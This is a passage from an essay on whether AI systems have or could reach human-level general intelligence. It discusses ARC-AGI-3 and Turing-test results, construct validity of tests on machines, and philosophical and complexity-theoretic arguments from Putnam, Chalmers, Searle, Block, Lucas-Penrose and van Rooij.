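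The rise is better evidence about learning than a high mark in a mathematics exam, because a player can't look up the rules of a hidden game. But developers can still train a model on similar games. A person who has played a thousand video games picks up the next one quickly, partly because she knows what games are usually like. Chollet's definition gives less credit for skill gained from that much experience, but the percentage of games solved doesn't measure how much practice a system had. Researchers would need to compare the models' training, or test the models on unfamiliar kinds of task, to find out how much of the rise came from a better ability to learn.

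### A chatbot that seemed more human than people

Turing's imitation game needs no list of abilities, because the interrogators decide what to ask. Johnson reports in an article for the University of California, San Diego, that researchers there ran a version of the game in March 2025. Interrogators judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they judged the actual humans to be human. Turing had predicted a rate of about 30 per cent.

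If interrogators have to choose between one person and one machine and cannot tell them apart, each should be chosen as the human about half of the time. GPT-4.5 was chosen 73 per cent of the time, so the interrogators evidently noticed some difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-4.5 matched their idea of how a person writes better than the real people did.

The result therefore depends partly on what interrogators believe about people and machines. An interrogator who knew the usual weaknesses of language models could test for them instead of making small talk. An interrogator could also return a week later and ask about the first conversation, which would expose any system that kept no memory of it. GPT-4.5's result is good evidence that a machine can seem human in a short typed conversation, but a conversation tests only a few of the things people can do.

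### Inferring general intelligence from behaviour

Chen and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from evidence of this kind. They start from a version of the human-task standard that requires a system to do "almost all" cognitive tasks a human can do. They argue that we judge whether another person is intelligent by what she says and what problems she can solve, without looking inside her head to check that she understands. They think we should judge machines the same way.

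Johnson describes three levels of evidence in the argument made by Chen and colleagues. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation, as in a Turing test. The second includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading language models of early 2026 had reached the first two levels, and that this is more than we ask of each other. A page of extracts from their work quotes their conclusion that "insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs do, too".

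They reply to several objections by pointing to people who have the same limitation. To the objection that language models invent facts, they answer that people have false memories. Some object that the models have no bodies, and they reply that Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. To the objection that models need far more examples than a child does, they answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good a player as one who took a year.

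The chess reply works only if intelligence is a matter of performance. By Chollet's definition, the faster learner is the more intelligent of the two. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Elisa Freschi adds that the gap between children and language models is far larger than the one between the chess players. She suggests that a child recognises a pattern, while a model relies on sheer quantity of data. The gap in data doesn't by itself show which process each one uses, since a child also starts with a brain that evolution has shaped.

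Memory is a harder case for Chen and colleagues, because "almost all" tasks seem to include remembering what happened yesterday. Another commenter at Daily Nous, David Duffy, compares language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who can't reliably form new memories. Duffy would not deny that these patients are generally intelligent, which seems to match how we talk about people. Such a patient would still lose marks for memory in *A Definition of AGI* and would fail the strict human-task standard. GPT-5's score of 57 per cent and the "yes" from Chen and colleagues can therefore describe much the same abilities.

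In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects that humans and language models are not equally mysterious black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces intelligent behaviour, and we have no explanation for that behaviour other than intelligence. But engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically optimising the prediction of tokens. He thinks this already explains what the models do, without any appeal to intelligence. In his view, establishing AGI would require evidence that the known mechanism could not fully account for a system's behaviour.

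That requirement is too strong. If neuroscientists explained all human behaviour by the activity of nerve cells, people would still be intelligent. An explanation of how something works and a description of what it does can both be true. The voltages in a pocket calculator fully explain the digits on its screen, and the calculator is still adding. Developers train the model to predict tokens, but knowing this is not enough to determine what calculations it has learned to carry out. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

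The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing at Daily Nous, makes a better argument from the same difference. He points out that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so behaviour alone can't be enough to show intelligence. When we infer that another person is intelligent, we also know that she has a human brain and is not reading answers off a phone. Maudlin compares this to judging whether fruit in a shop is real. A glance is usually enough, but not if we know that many people are making convincing fakes.

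Maudlin shows that it can be reasonable to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person. His argument is not evidence that language models work like a table of stored answers, and a good score on hidden ARC games is evidence against the simplest version of that idea. His argument is strongest when the question is whether a machine thinks as we do. Chen and colleagues say that intelligence need not follow the human model, so even if they are right about general intelligence, they have not shown that machines and people share a mechanism.

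### Whether a test measures the same thing in a machine

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists check this partly by looking at what else a score predicts. If people who do well on a memory test also learn a new job faster, that supports the test's validity. These checks provide evidence about people, who all have similar brains and childhoods. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still need to find out how a machine's score on each faculty relates to its performance in real work.

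A test designed for people can measure something different in a machine, as GPT-4's results for reading and writing show. *A Definition of AGI* gave it no marks for recognising letters, which includes filling in the gap in "do_r", and full marks for writing clear paragraphs. A teacher would rightly infer that a child who couldn't recognise letters couldn't write an essay either. The inference fails for GPT-4 because it receives text as tokens and does not see the individual letters. The question about letters tests a basic step in human reading, but for a language model it mostly tests the ability to work out how a token is spelled.

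To repeat a spoken list of nonsense words in alphabetical order, a person must hold the words in mind while reordering them. A language model has the list in its input the whole time, so the task is closer to sorting words on a page. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for this kind of textual working memory. The marks reflect what the models can do with a short list, but they are poor evidence that either model has anything like a person's working memory.

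Correlations between abilities can mislead in a similar way. In people, they are the main evidence for a general factor in intelligence. Scores for different abilities may also rise together across AI systems, but because some systems were trained with more computing than others. *A Definition of AGI* cites research by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, who found that many capabilities of these systems are closely related to the amount of computing used in training. A company that spends ten times as much on training may improve its model at both history and algebra, which would produce a correlation even if the model used separate methods for the two subjects. Correlations across models also don't guarantee that any one model is balanced, since GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero in memory.

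A language model can also score well on a test without having the ability being tested, because its training data may include thousands of similar exams. Similarly, a student who has seen an exam in advance may get full marks without understanding the subject. *A Definition of AGI* recommends rewording the questions or using similar but different ones. If a small change in wording causes a large drop in the score, the original score partly reflected familiarity with the questions.

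The scores are still useful. Passing a fair sample of accounting problems is direct evidence that a system can solve problems of that kind, whatever happens inside it, and an employer may need nothing more. But separate tests are needed to show whether the system can notice that a client is lying or learn next year's tax rules from a colleague, even though one might reasonably infer these abilities in a person who passed.

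To test learning, an examiner can give people and machines the same new task and compare how quickly they improve. ARC-AGI-3 does something like this within a single game. Only a longer test, perhaps a month of training for an unfamiliar job, could show whether a system keeps what it learns and builds on it as a person does.

Scores tell us least about how a system reaches its answers, because two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. Their mistakes are more informative. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize compared the two models' recorded moves and written reasoning with a correct strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to look for recurring kinds of failure, and had a person check the findings. This can reveal that two models with almost equally low scores fail in different ways. But a model's written reasoning may leave out or misdescribe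 the calculations that led to a move. People can also be wrong about how they reached a decision, so psychologists use reaction times and brain recordings as well as asking them.

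## Philosophical arguments about minds in other materials

Even perfect test scores would not show that a machine thinks the way a person does. Philosophers have tried to determine whether a machine could think that way, mostly by imagining machines that nobody has built. But the best-known argument that minds do not depend on a particular material began with real animals.

### Putnam's octopuses

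In the 1960s some philosophers held that each kind of mental state simply is a kind of brain state, just as water is H₂O. Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), argued that this was very probably false:

1. If hunger is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain, then every hungry creature must be in that state, and no other creature can be.
2. The same must be true of every other mental state, because the theory is meant to cover them all.
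3. Mammals and octopuses share some mental states, such as hunger.
4. It is overwhelmingly likely that at least one of these shared states has a different physical and chemical basis in mammals and in octopuses.
5. So the theory is very probably false.

Putnam admitted that step 4 could be wrong. Octopus and mammal eyes evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and ended up with almost the same structure. Evolution might also have arrived at the same brain state for hunger every time, but he thought this was an ambitious assumption.

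Putnam instead proposed an early form of functionalism, in which a mental state is a functional state of the whole organism. He pictured an organism as something like a Turing machine, with senses and muscles in place of the tape and rules that give only the probability of what happens next. On this view, pain is roughly the state of receiving signals from organs that detect damage, when the organism strongly prefers not to receive them. He also pointed out that we recognize hunger in animals by how they behave. If two animals behave alike, that is some evidence of similar functional organization, but much weaker evidence of similar brain chemistry.

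David Lewis replied in 1969 that a mental state could be one brain state in humans and a different one in octopuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes his comparison with a lottery, in which the winning number can be 03 one week and 61 another. Lewis's reply saves a version of the theory that Putnam attacked, but it doesn't rule out thinking machines, because a mental state such as hunger might be yet another physical state in a robot.

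However, the octopus case involves only nerve cells, as does the comparison between human and bee memory. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues warn in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) that evidence that a mental state has several physical forms does not show that it could occur in any material.

### How often different mechanisms do the same job

Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), examined the usual examples of multiple realization and concluded that the evidence for it is "much weaker than is commonly supposed". Any two things are alike in some ways and different in others, so they first needed a standard. By theirs, two things are multiple realizations of a kind if they meet four conditions:

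- They belong to the same kind under one way of classifying things.
- They belong to different kinds under another.
- The features that make them different under the second classification are among those that make them the same under the first.
- The difference between them is more than the ordinary variation among members of the kind.

Two corkscrews with different-coloured handles fail the third condition, because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. Two with slightly different handle lengths fail the fourth. Handle length affects how a corkscrew works, but a small difference doesn't make a new kind of corkscrew. A corkscrew and a pump that forces the cork out with compressed air would presumably pass.

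Many of the usual examples fail by this standard. For example, people with normal colour vision have slightly different light-sensitive pigments in their eyes, which Polger and Shapiro count as individual variation. They also argue that the brain's ability to reorganise itself, the separate evolution of similar traits, and AI are not good evidence that mental states can have very different physical forms.

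Their objection weakens step 4 of Putnam's argument, because an octopus's hunger isn't a counterexample if it depends on much the same mechanism as ours. But the objection is not evidence that silicon can't think. Every natural brain is made of cells, so a shortage of examples in nature is weak evidence about what engineers could build. AI isn't a clear example yet either, because a language model would count as one only if we already knew that it shared some mental state with us, such as belief.

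Under Polger and Shapiro's standard, a change of material also does not count as multiple realization if the mechanism stays the same. A titanium corkscrew, for example, works the same way as a steel one. Seth points out that if a silicon part had all the same relevant causes and effects as a neuron, mental states could carry over to silicon without multiple realization in this sense. He doubts that such a part is physically possible.

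### Emulating a whole brain

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives an argument that does not depend on other animals. To emulate a brain, in his sense, is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce roughly how the person behaves. His argument is:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
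4. So there will be AI before long, unless something such as a disaster or a decision not to build it gets in the way.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. He defines a machine as any complex system whose parts interact according to laws, such as a heart or a kidney.

He supports premise 2 partly by claiming that a simulation can follow microscopic physical processes as closely as one likes. This assumption about physics goes beyond the Church–Turing thesis, and even if it is true, the simulation may not be feasible.

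Some critics, including Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus, deny that a computer could ever emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that an artificial system need not be a conventional computer. If brains rely on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose thinks, engineers could perhaps build a device that uses them too. This reply protects his conclusion about artificial intelligence but gives up the claim that an ordinary computer would be enough.

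John Searle and Ned Block object to premise 3, arguing that an emulated brain might behave like a person without having a mind or being intelligent. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. Premise 3 is then almost true by definition, since a system has to reproduce the person's behaviour to count as an emulation. For anyone who accepts that measure and agrees that the brain is a machine, the argument depends on premise 2.

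### Replacing neurons one at a time

Suppose a surgeon replaces one of a woman's neurons with a silicon device that responds to every combination of incoming signals exactly as the neuron would have. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so they respond in the same way, and her behaviour doesn't change. The surgeon replaces another neuron, then another, until her whole brain is silicon.

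If the devices also change with experience as neurons do, she can still do her job and learn a new one just as quickly. By assumption, her silicon brain performs and learns as well as the original. It also has the same mechanism at the level of signals between neurons.

Chalmers uses the case to argue that she would stay conscious, which follows less directly. Her consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade or remain. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny part would have to be enough to end it. If it faded, she might at some stage see only in black and white while still sincerely describing the colours of a sunset, and her behaviour would not show that anything was wrong. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that she would remain fully conscious.

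Seth reports Block's objection that this begs the question. If consciousness depends on living material, her experience would change as the surgeon replaced that material. Seth adds that she might not notice, because experience can change without the person being aware of the change. This dispute doesn't affect her intelligence, since she would still pass an accountancy exam if she lost all consciousness but behaved exactly as before.

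Both uses of the case rely on the premise that an artificial part can replace a neuron and play the same causal role. Chalmers acknowledges that this is "a substantive claim". The premise would be false for digital parts if a neuron responded to its inputs in a way that no computer can calculate.

Replacing neurons with silicon parts could also fail for practical reasons. Seth gives an example from the philosopher Rosa Cao. Neurons use nitric oxide as a chemical messenger, and it spreads freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. A part that copied only the electrical signals between neurons would leave out some of what neurons do.

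A simpler version of the argument, that replacing every neuron can't make a difference because replacing one doesn't, is a bad one. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that removing every neuron makes no noticeable difference, because removing one doesn't. If the replacement parts were slightly imperfect, small errors could add up over the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons.

However, the argument about intelligence still works if the parts are imperfect. Coffee alters how neurons respond, and people remain intelligent after drinking it. If the silicon brain led the woman to make different but equally good decisions, she would be no less intelligent. Chalmers's argument about consciousness has less room for error, because it assumes her behaviour stays the same. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks replacing living parts with silicon would inevitably change how the brain works and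 how the person behaves. If so, there is much less reason to assume her consciousness would survive.

### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle argued against the claim that running the right program is enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in stories and questions written in Chinese. Searle knows no Chinese, but he matches the characters to the rules by their shapes and passes back the characters the rules specify. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. If a man in a story storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger is burnt, Searle can answer correctly that the man didn't eat it, without knowing the story is about food.

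Searle argued that a computer running a program only handles symbols according to their shapes, as he does in the room. Following the rules doesn't make him understand Chinese, so he concluded that it wouldn't make a computer understand Chinese either. He discussed several replies, three of which are especially well known.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system, like a computer's processor, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

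This answer assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no process he carries out in his head can understand it. Computers give some reason to doubt this, because a laptop can imitate an old games console, and the imitation console can play games that the laptop can't run directly. Similarly, the program that Searle has memorised might understand Chinese although he doesn't. The Chinese room doesn't rule this out, though Searle thought it was absurd. However, the only reason the systems reply gives for believing that the system understands Chinese is the quality of its answers.

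Our imagination is also hard to trust when a process is this large. A language model that uses 500 billion weights per token does about a trillion arithmetic operations to produce each one. At one operation per second, Searle would need more than 30,000 years to write one word.

The robot reply is that the computer should control a robot that can see, walk and pick things up, so that its symbol for "hamburger" is connected with actual hamburgers. Searle answered that this concedes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives come from a camera, and some of those he passes out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing. Here too he infers what the whole robot understands from what the man inside it understands. Seen from outside, a robot that fetches a hamburger when someone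 asks for one in Chinese seems to have a better claim to know the word than a room that only exchanges notes.

In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies every neuron firing in a native Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story and answers questions about it. Searle replaced the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with a connection for every synapse, or junction between neurons. The water flows in the same pattern as the signals in her brain, and the correct answers come out. Searle thought it was obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

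Searle believed that machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines. He accepted that an artificial machine could think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. But he didn't identify those powers, so engineers can't use his argument to check whether a silicon part has them.

The Chinese room is often cited against AGI, but Searle assumes that its answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument can't show that there is any mental task a computer can't do. If understanding a story means being able to summarise it, explain it and answer questions about it, the room as a whole can do that, however slowly. If understanding requires that the words mean something to someone who experiences them, the argument is at least partly about consciousness.

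### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle also argued that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, so we shouldn't expect a simulated mind to understand anything. Chandaria and colleagues reply that a simulated calculator really calculates. If someone types 2 + 2 into a program that imitates a calculator's circuits, the program does the sum and gives 4. Digital money is also real money, though nobody can eat a simulated curry. A simulation of a storm keeps the mathematical pattern but leaves out the water, so it isn't a storm, whereas a simulated calculation is a real one because a calculation needs only the pattern.

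Chalmers makes the same distinction using the term "organizational invariant", which means a property that any two systems with the same pattern of causes and effects must share. Being a computer is an organizational invariant, unlike being wet.

One way to test whether intelligence resembles calculation is to ask whether a simulation's output could replace the real thing. Simulated rain can't water a garden, but a publisher could print a simulated translator's translation, and a simulated chess player could beat a real opponent. In performance and learning, then, intelligence resembles calculation. Seth accepts that a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may count as the real thing, because intelligence is broadly about what a system does. For physical tasks such as removing an appendix, someone would first have to connect the simulation to a robot.

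How accurate a brain simulation needs to be depends on its purpose. A simulated storm drifts away from the real one as small errors grow, and a simulated brain would probably do the same. The drift would matter to someone who wanted to predict what a particular doctor will say next week, but it might not matter to a patient who only wanted a correct diagnosis.

Whether a simulated brain would share the human mechanism depends on what "mechanism" means. It could share the pattern of steps but not the physical process, because a chip that simulates a synapse doesn't release any chemicals. Searle's comparison with the storm works only if understanding depends on the physical process, which is what he needed to prove.

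### Block's lookup table

Maudlin's example of a large table of stored answers goes back to a machine Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place within, say, an hour. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything typed so far and types the next line from it. The machine could pass Turing's test, but Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster, because its programmers had done all the thinking.

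No one could build the table. If the interrogator asked ten questions, each chosen from only a billion possible sentences, the table would need (10⁹)¹⁰ = 10⁹⁰ rows, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar describes a version with a body. A computer running a gigantic set of spreadsheets takes over from a person's brain and exchanges wireless signals with the body's nerves. At each moment, the computer looks up the current sensory signals in the first column of the open sheet. The second column gives the signals to send to the muscles, and the third gives the number of the sheet to open next. The spreadsheets are so complete that the body behaves exactly as it would have with its original brain.

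This body would even seem to learn. If someone taught it a new card game, the computer would switch to sheets listing the moves of a person who had just learned it. Tests of performance and learning could not distinguish it from a human, but its mechanism would be completely different. It would have almost no intelligence by Chollet's definition and a great deal by Legg and Hutter's.

The example separates two kinds of functionalism. For functionalists about whole behaviour, only the way outputs depend on inputs matters. For functionalists about internal organization, the steps in between matter as well. Pelczar places both views on a range between behaviourism and a view he calls organicism, which requires a biological organism:

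| View | What a mind requires | Body run by spreadsheets | Silicon brain organized like a human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | The right tendencies to behave | Has a mind | Has a mind |
| Functionalism about whole behaviour | A brain, natural or artificial, with the right relation between inputs and outputs | Has a mind | Has a mind |
| Functionalism about internal organization | The right steps between inputs and outputs | May have no mind | Has a mind |
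| Organicism | A living organism | Has no mind | Has no mind |

Putnam uses an example to argue against behaviourism. If a surgeon cuts all the motor nerves of two animals, neither can move, so they have the same tendencies to behave. But if the surgeon also cuts the pain fibres of one, only the other can still feel pain. A functionalist about whole behaviour can explain this difference, because the two brains receive different inputs.

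Pelczar defends functionalism about whole behaviour, at least for thinking, and therefore accepts that the body run by spreadsheets thinks. Most functionalists disagree. The table shows why identical behaviour does not prove that a machine has the same mechanism as a person. It matters much less for what real machines can do, because no real computer could store it. A machine that handles a wide range of new conversations must therefore work out at least some of its answers, though not necessarily as people do.

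### Whether a rock runs a program

Functionalists about internal organization assume that there is a fact about how a system is organized. Putnam later doubted this, arguing in 1988 that almost any object can count as running almost any program. Suppose a program alternates between states A and B. A rock's exact physical state changes slightly every minute, so one can label its state at 12:00 "A", its state at 12:01 "B", its state at 12:02 "A" again, and so on. If such labelling is enough to run a program, a rock can have the same internal organization as a person, and a functionalist could distinguish them only by their behaviour.

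Shagrir explains in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that Chalmers replied that the labels only describe what the rock happened to do. To run a program, a system must also be one that would have followed the program's other rules if it had been in other states, and it must have separate parts that affect one another as the program requires. Very few objects meet these conditions for a complicated program.

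Shagrir accepts this but thinks a problem remains. He describes an electronic part with two inputs. Its output is above 5 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, below 2.5 if both are below 2.5, and in between otherwise. If only voltages above 5 count as 1, the part is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If everything above 2.5 counts as 1, the same part is an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. Shagrir argues that engineers could use parts like this to build a system that runs two complicated programs at once. If running the right program is enough for a mind, the system might have two minds. Chalmers accepts that one piece of matter could have more than one mind.

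The ambiguity matters less when judging performance. If the device controls a robot, observers can see whether the robot does the job, whichever program they think the device is running.

### Seth's biological naturalism

Searle called his view biological naturalism. Seth uses the name for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He argues that the brain's predictions serve above all to keep the body alive, for example by regulating blood pressure, and that our experiences are bound up with this task. Even a single neuron constantly maintains and rebuilds itself, so a brain has no sharp division between hardware and software. Seth does not claim to have proved conscious machines impossible. He thinks they would become more plausible the more they resembled brains or living things, and he doesn't require life to be based on carbon.

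Biological naturalism is not a claim about intelligence, but Seth raises the possibility that some forms of intelligence depend on features of living tissue that no computer could simulate well enough.

The claim that biology matters to minds can mean two different things. According to Pelczar, Cao thinks that only biological material can do some of the jobs a mind requires. Block thinks that biology may be necessary for consciousness even if another material could do all those jobs. If Cao is right, engineers may be unable to build a silicon brain that works as well as a living one. If Block is right, they might succeed, but the silicon brain might not be conscious.

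### What imagined cases can show

A thought experiment can reveal a contradiction without anyone building anything. Galileo used one to argue against the belief that heavier objects always fall faster. If that were true, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow the heavy one down. But the pair is heavier than either stone, so it should also fall faster than the heavy stone alone. The pair can't do both, so the belief must be wrong.

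Block's thought experiment works in a similar way. Anyone who thinks that intelligence is nothing more than the right behaviour must either call his machine, which is a lookup table, intelligent or give up that view. The argument only requires the machine to be conceivable, so it doesn't matter that the machine would be too big to fit in the universe.

The neuron-replacement case also reveals a contradiction. Someone who accepts that silicon parts have taken over everything a person's neurons do to produce behaviour can't also insist that she must have become worse at her job. But the case can't show that such parts are possible. Seth objects to arguments that ask us to "just imagine" a silicon brain, because we learn little about our own world from a situation that we have good reason to think could never occur in it. We can imagine a wheel that drives a mill forever without a source of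 energy, but that doesn't make one possible. Engineers can't tell whether a silicon part could replace a neuron until they know everything the neuron contributes, which requires experiments on real neurons.

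## Attempted proofs that computers cannot reach human intelligence

Mathematical arguments promise to settle the question without waiting for experiments on neurons. One of them favours computers. It resembles Chalmers's argument about emulating a brain, but makes no prediction about when anyone will do it. It has two premises:

1. A person's behaviour results from physical processes in the brain and body, together with whatever reaches the senses.
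2. A computer can calculate those processes accurately enough to preserve the person's abilities.

It follows that some program, given the same inputs as a person, would respond with the same skill.

The second premise is an assumption about physics that goes beyond the Church–Turing thesis. It doesn't require the simulation to be perfectly accurate. Neurons are noisy, and a brain keeps working through small changes in temperature and blood chemistry, so a simulation can probably ignore details smaller than these disturbances. If some events in neurons are truly random, the program can draw random numbers with the same probabilities.

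The conclusion covers learning as well as performance, because learning is also a physical change in the brain. But the conclusion is only that a suitable program exists. Finding the program might require a map of every synapse that nobody can make. The argument would be just as sound even if the program took a thousand years to run for each second of thought, because a Turing machine has unlimited time. A critic can therefore deny that the program exists, or accept that it exists but deny that anyone could find it.

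### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms and rules that a machine can apply, if it covers enough arithmetic, leaves some true statements about arithmetic that it can't prove. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

A similar result about programs is easier to follow. Suppose a program called Prover prints proofs that various programs will never stop, and is never wrong. A programmer writes a second program, Checker, which runs Prover and stops only if Prover proves that Checker never stops. If Prover ever printed that proof, Checker would stop, and Prover would have been wrong. Since Prover is never wrong, it never prints the proof. Checker therefore runs forever, but Prover can't prove that it does.

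The philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem in 1961 to argue that the mind is not a machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) sets out both versions. In outline:

1. Suppose that a machine, M, can prove exactly those statements about arithmetic that a human mathematician can come to know.
2. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true statement, G, that M can't prove.
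3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So she can do something that M can't, and M does not match her after all.
5. The same reasoning works for every other machine, so no machine matches her.

The argument depends on step 3, which is doubtful. We know that Checker runs forever only because we assumed that Prover is never wrong. Without that assumption, we know only that *if* Prover is never wrong, Checker runs forever, and a machine can prove this conditional statement too. Putnam made this objection in 1960, the year before Lucas published his argument.

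To know that G is true, the mathematician has to know that M is consistent. But M is supposed to match her own mathematical knowledge, so she would have to know that her own reasoning never leads to a contradiction, which nobody knows about themselves. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that he took to be truths of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. M might also be a program with billions of lines. She could read it without realising that it matched her own reasoning, and would then have no reason to believe that it was consistent.

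In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Anyone else can see that it is true and say so, but if Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. This doesn't make Lucas less intelligent than other people. Similarly, a machine that can't prove its own G need not be less intelligent than someone who can.

Penrose answers that mathematicians find and correct their mistakes, so the argument should be about an idealised mathematician who makes none. But real mathematicians make mistakes, and as Turing pointed out in 1947, Gödel's theorem does not limit programs that are allowed to make them too. A real mathematician also proves only a finite number of theorems in her lifetime, and some program prints exactly those. So the argument can't show that any person's actual performance is beyond a computer. At most it concerns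 an idealised person's ability at one task, recognising mathematical truths.

### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept, unlike Lucas, that thinking may be a form of computation, in which case a program for human-like behaviour exists. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they claim to prove that nobody could find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

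They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect examples of what people do in different situations. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A string of up to *n* bits describes each situation, *s*. Of all the possible behaviours, *B*, only some, *Bₛ*, are human-like in that situation. Dr Ingenia has to find a program, *A*, that fits in her computer's memory and satisfies:

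P(*A*(*s*) is in *Bₛ*) ≥ |*Bₛ*| ÷ |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The vertical bars mean "the number of", so the fraction is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random. Dr Ingenia's program has to beat that rate by *ε*(*n*), which may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by a fixed power of *n*. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, 10 of them are human-like, *n* is 100 and *ε*(*n*) is 1/*n*². Random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time, so her program needs to succeed only 1.01 per cent of the time. Her method for finding the program is also allowed to fail often.

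Van Rooij and colleagues argue that this problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve every case of it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the case's size. They use a reduction, which is an argument that a fast solution to one problem would also give a fast solution to another that is already known to be intractable. The other problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance, in which the input is strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a small, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to tell which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, given standard but unproven assumptions in computer science.

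Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", and test the resulting program on new examples. If the program did clearly better than a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, because the promise rules out anything in between. If many attempts all failed, there would almost certainly be no perfect program. She would then have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so she can't have a fast learning method.

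Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that behaves unlike a person in a vast number of situations. In their view, people who find a system very human-like haven't tested it hard enough. They also argue that engineers can't get round the problem by having systems learn each human ability separately, because if the parts could be learned and combined quickly, so could the whole, which their argument rules out.

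### Whether human behaviour is a hard case

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. Dr Ingenia's task is to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the reduction gives her method the strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. The proof therefore rules out only a method that can learn from almost any source of examples. Dr Ingenia only needs a method that can learn from human behaviour, and such a method might fail completely on Perfect-vs-Chance.

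Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would also rule out tasks that computers can already do. Nothing in the proof changes if we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs that neural networks learned to classify well in 2012. The proof would even imply that no machine can learn to sort dark pictures from bright ones.

Planning a party gives a small example of the difference between a hard problem and a hard case. Suppose the host has a list of rules about who may come, and wants to know whether any guest list satisfies all of them. With 50 possible guests, there are about a million billion guest lists. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every set of rules. But suppose the rules are:

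- Ann or Bob must come.
- If Bob comes, Cal must come.
- Cal and Dee can't both come.
- Ann or Dee must come.

If Ann stays at home, Bob has to come, so Cal has to come, so Dee can't. That breaks the last rule, so Ann must come, and inviting her alone satisfies every rule. Each rule mentions only two people, so a decision about one person settles what the rule requires of the other. With 50 guests and 100 rules of this kind, a computer needs roughly 10,000 steps at most. A rule such as "Ann, Bob or Cal must come" is different, because leaving Ann out still leaves a choice between Bob and Cal, and such choices can multiply. Showing that a particular list is hard therefore requires looking at its rules. Guerzhoy makes the same point with the technical version of this problem. Van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

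The proof does limit the source of examples in one way, because a fast program has to be able to generate them. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has treated this limit as significant. But the proof still allows sources that look nothing like human behaviour, such as a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can feasibly recover it.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour is unlearnable because people can follow complicated algorithms, perhaps including scrambling ones. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that learning may become much easier if the examples include their written steps. If someone encodes messages with a secret random key, no machine can learn to predict the result, but no other person can either, so this failure would not make the machine less capable than people.

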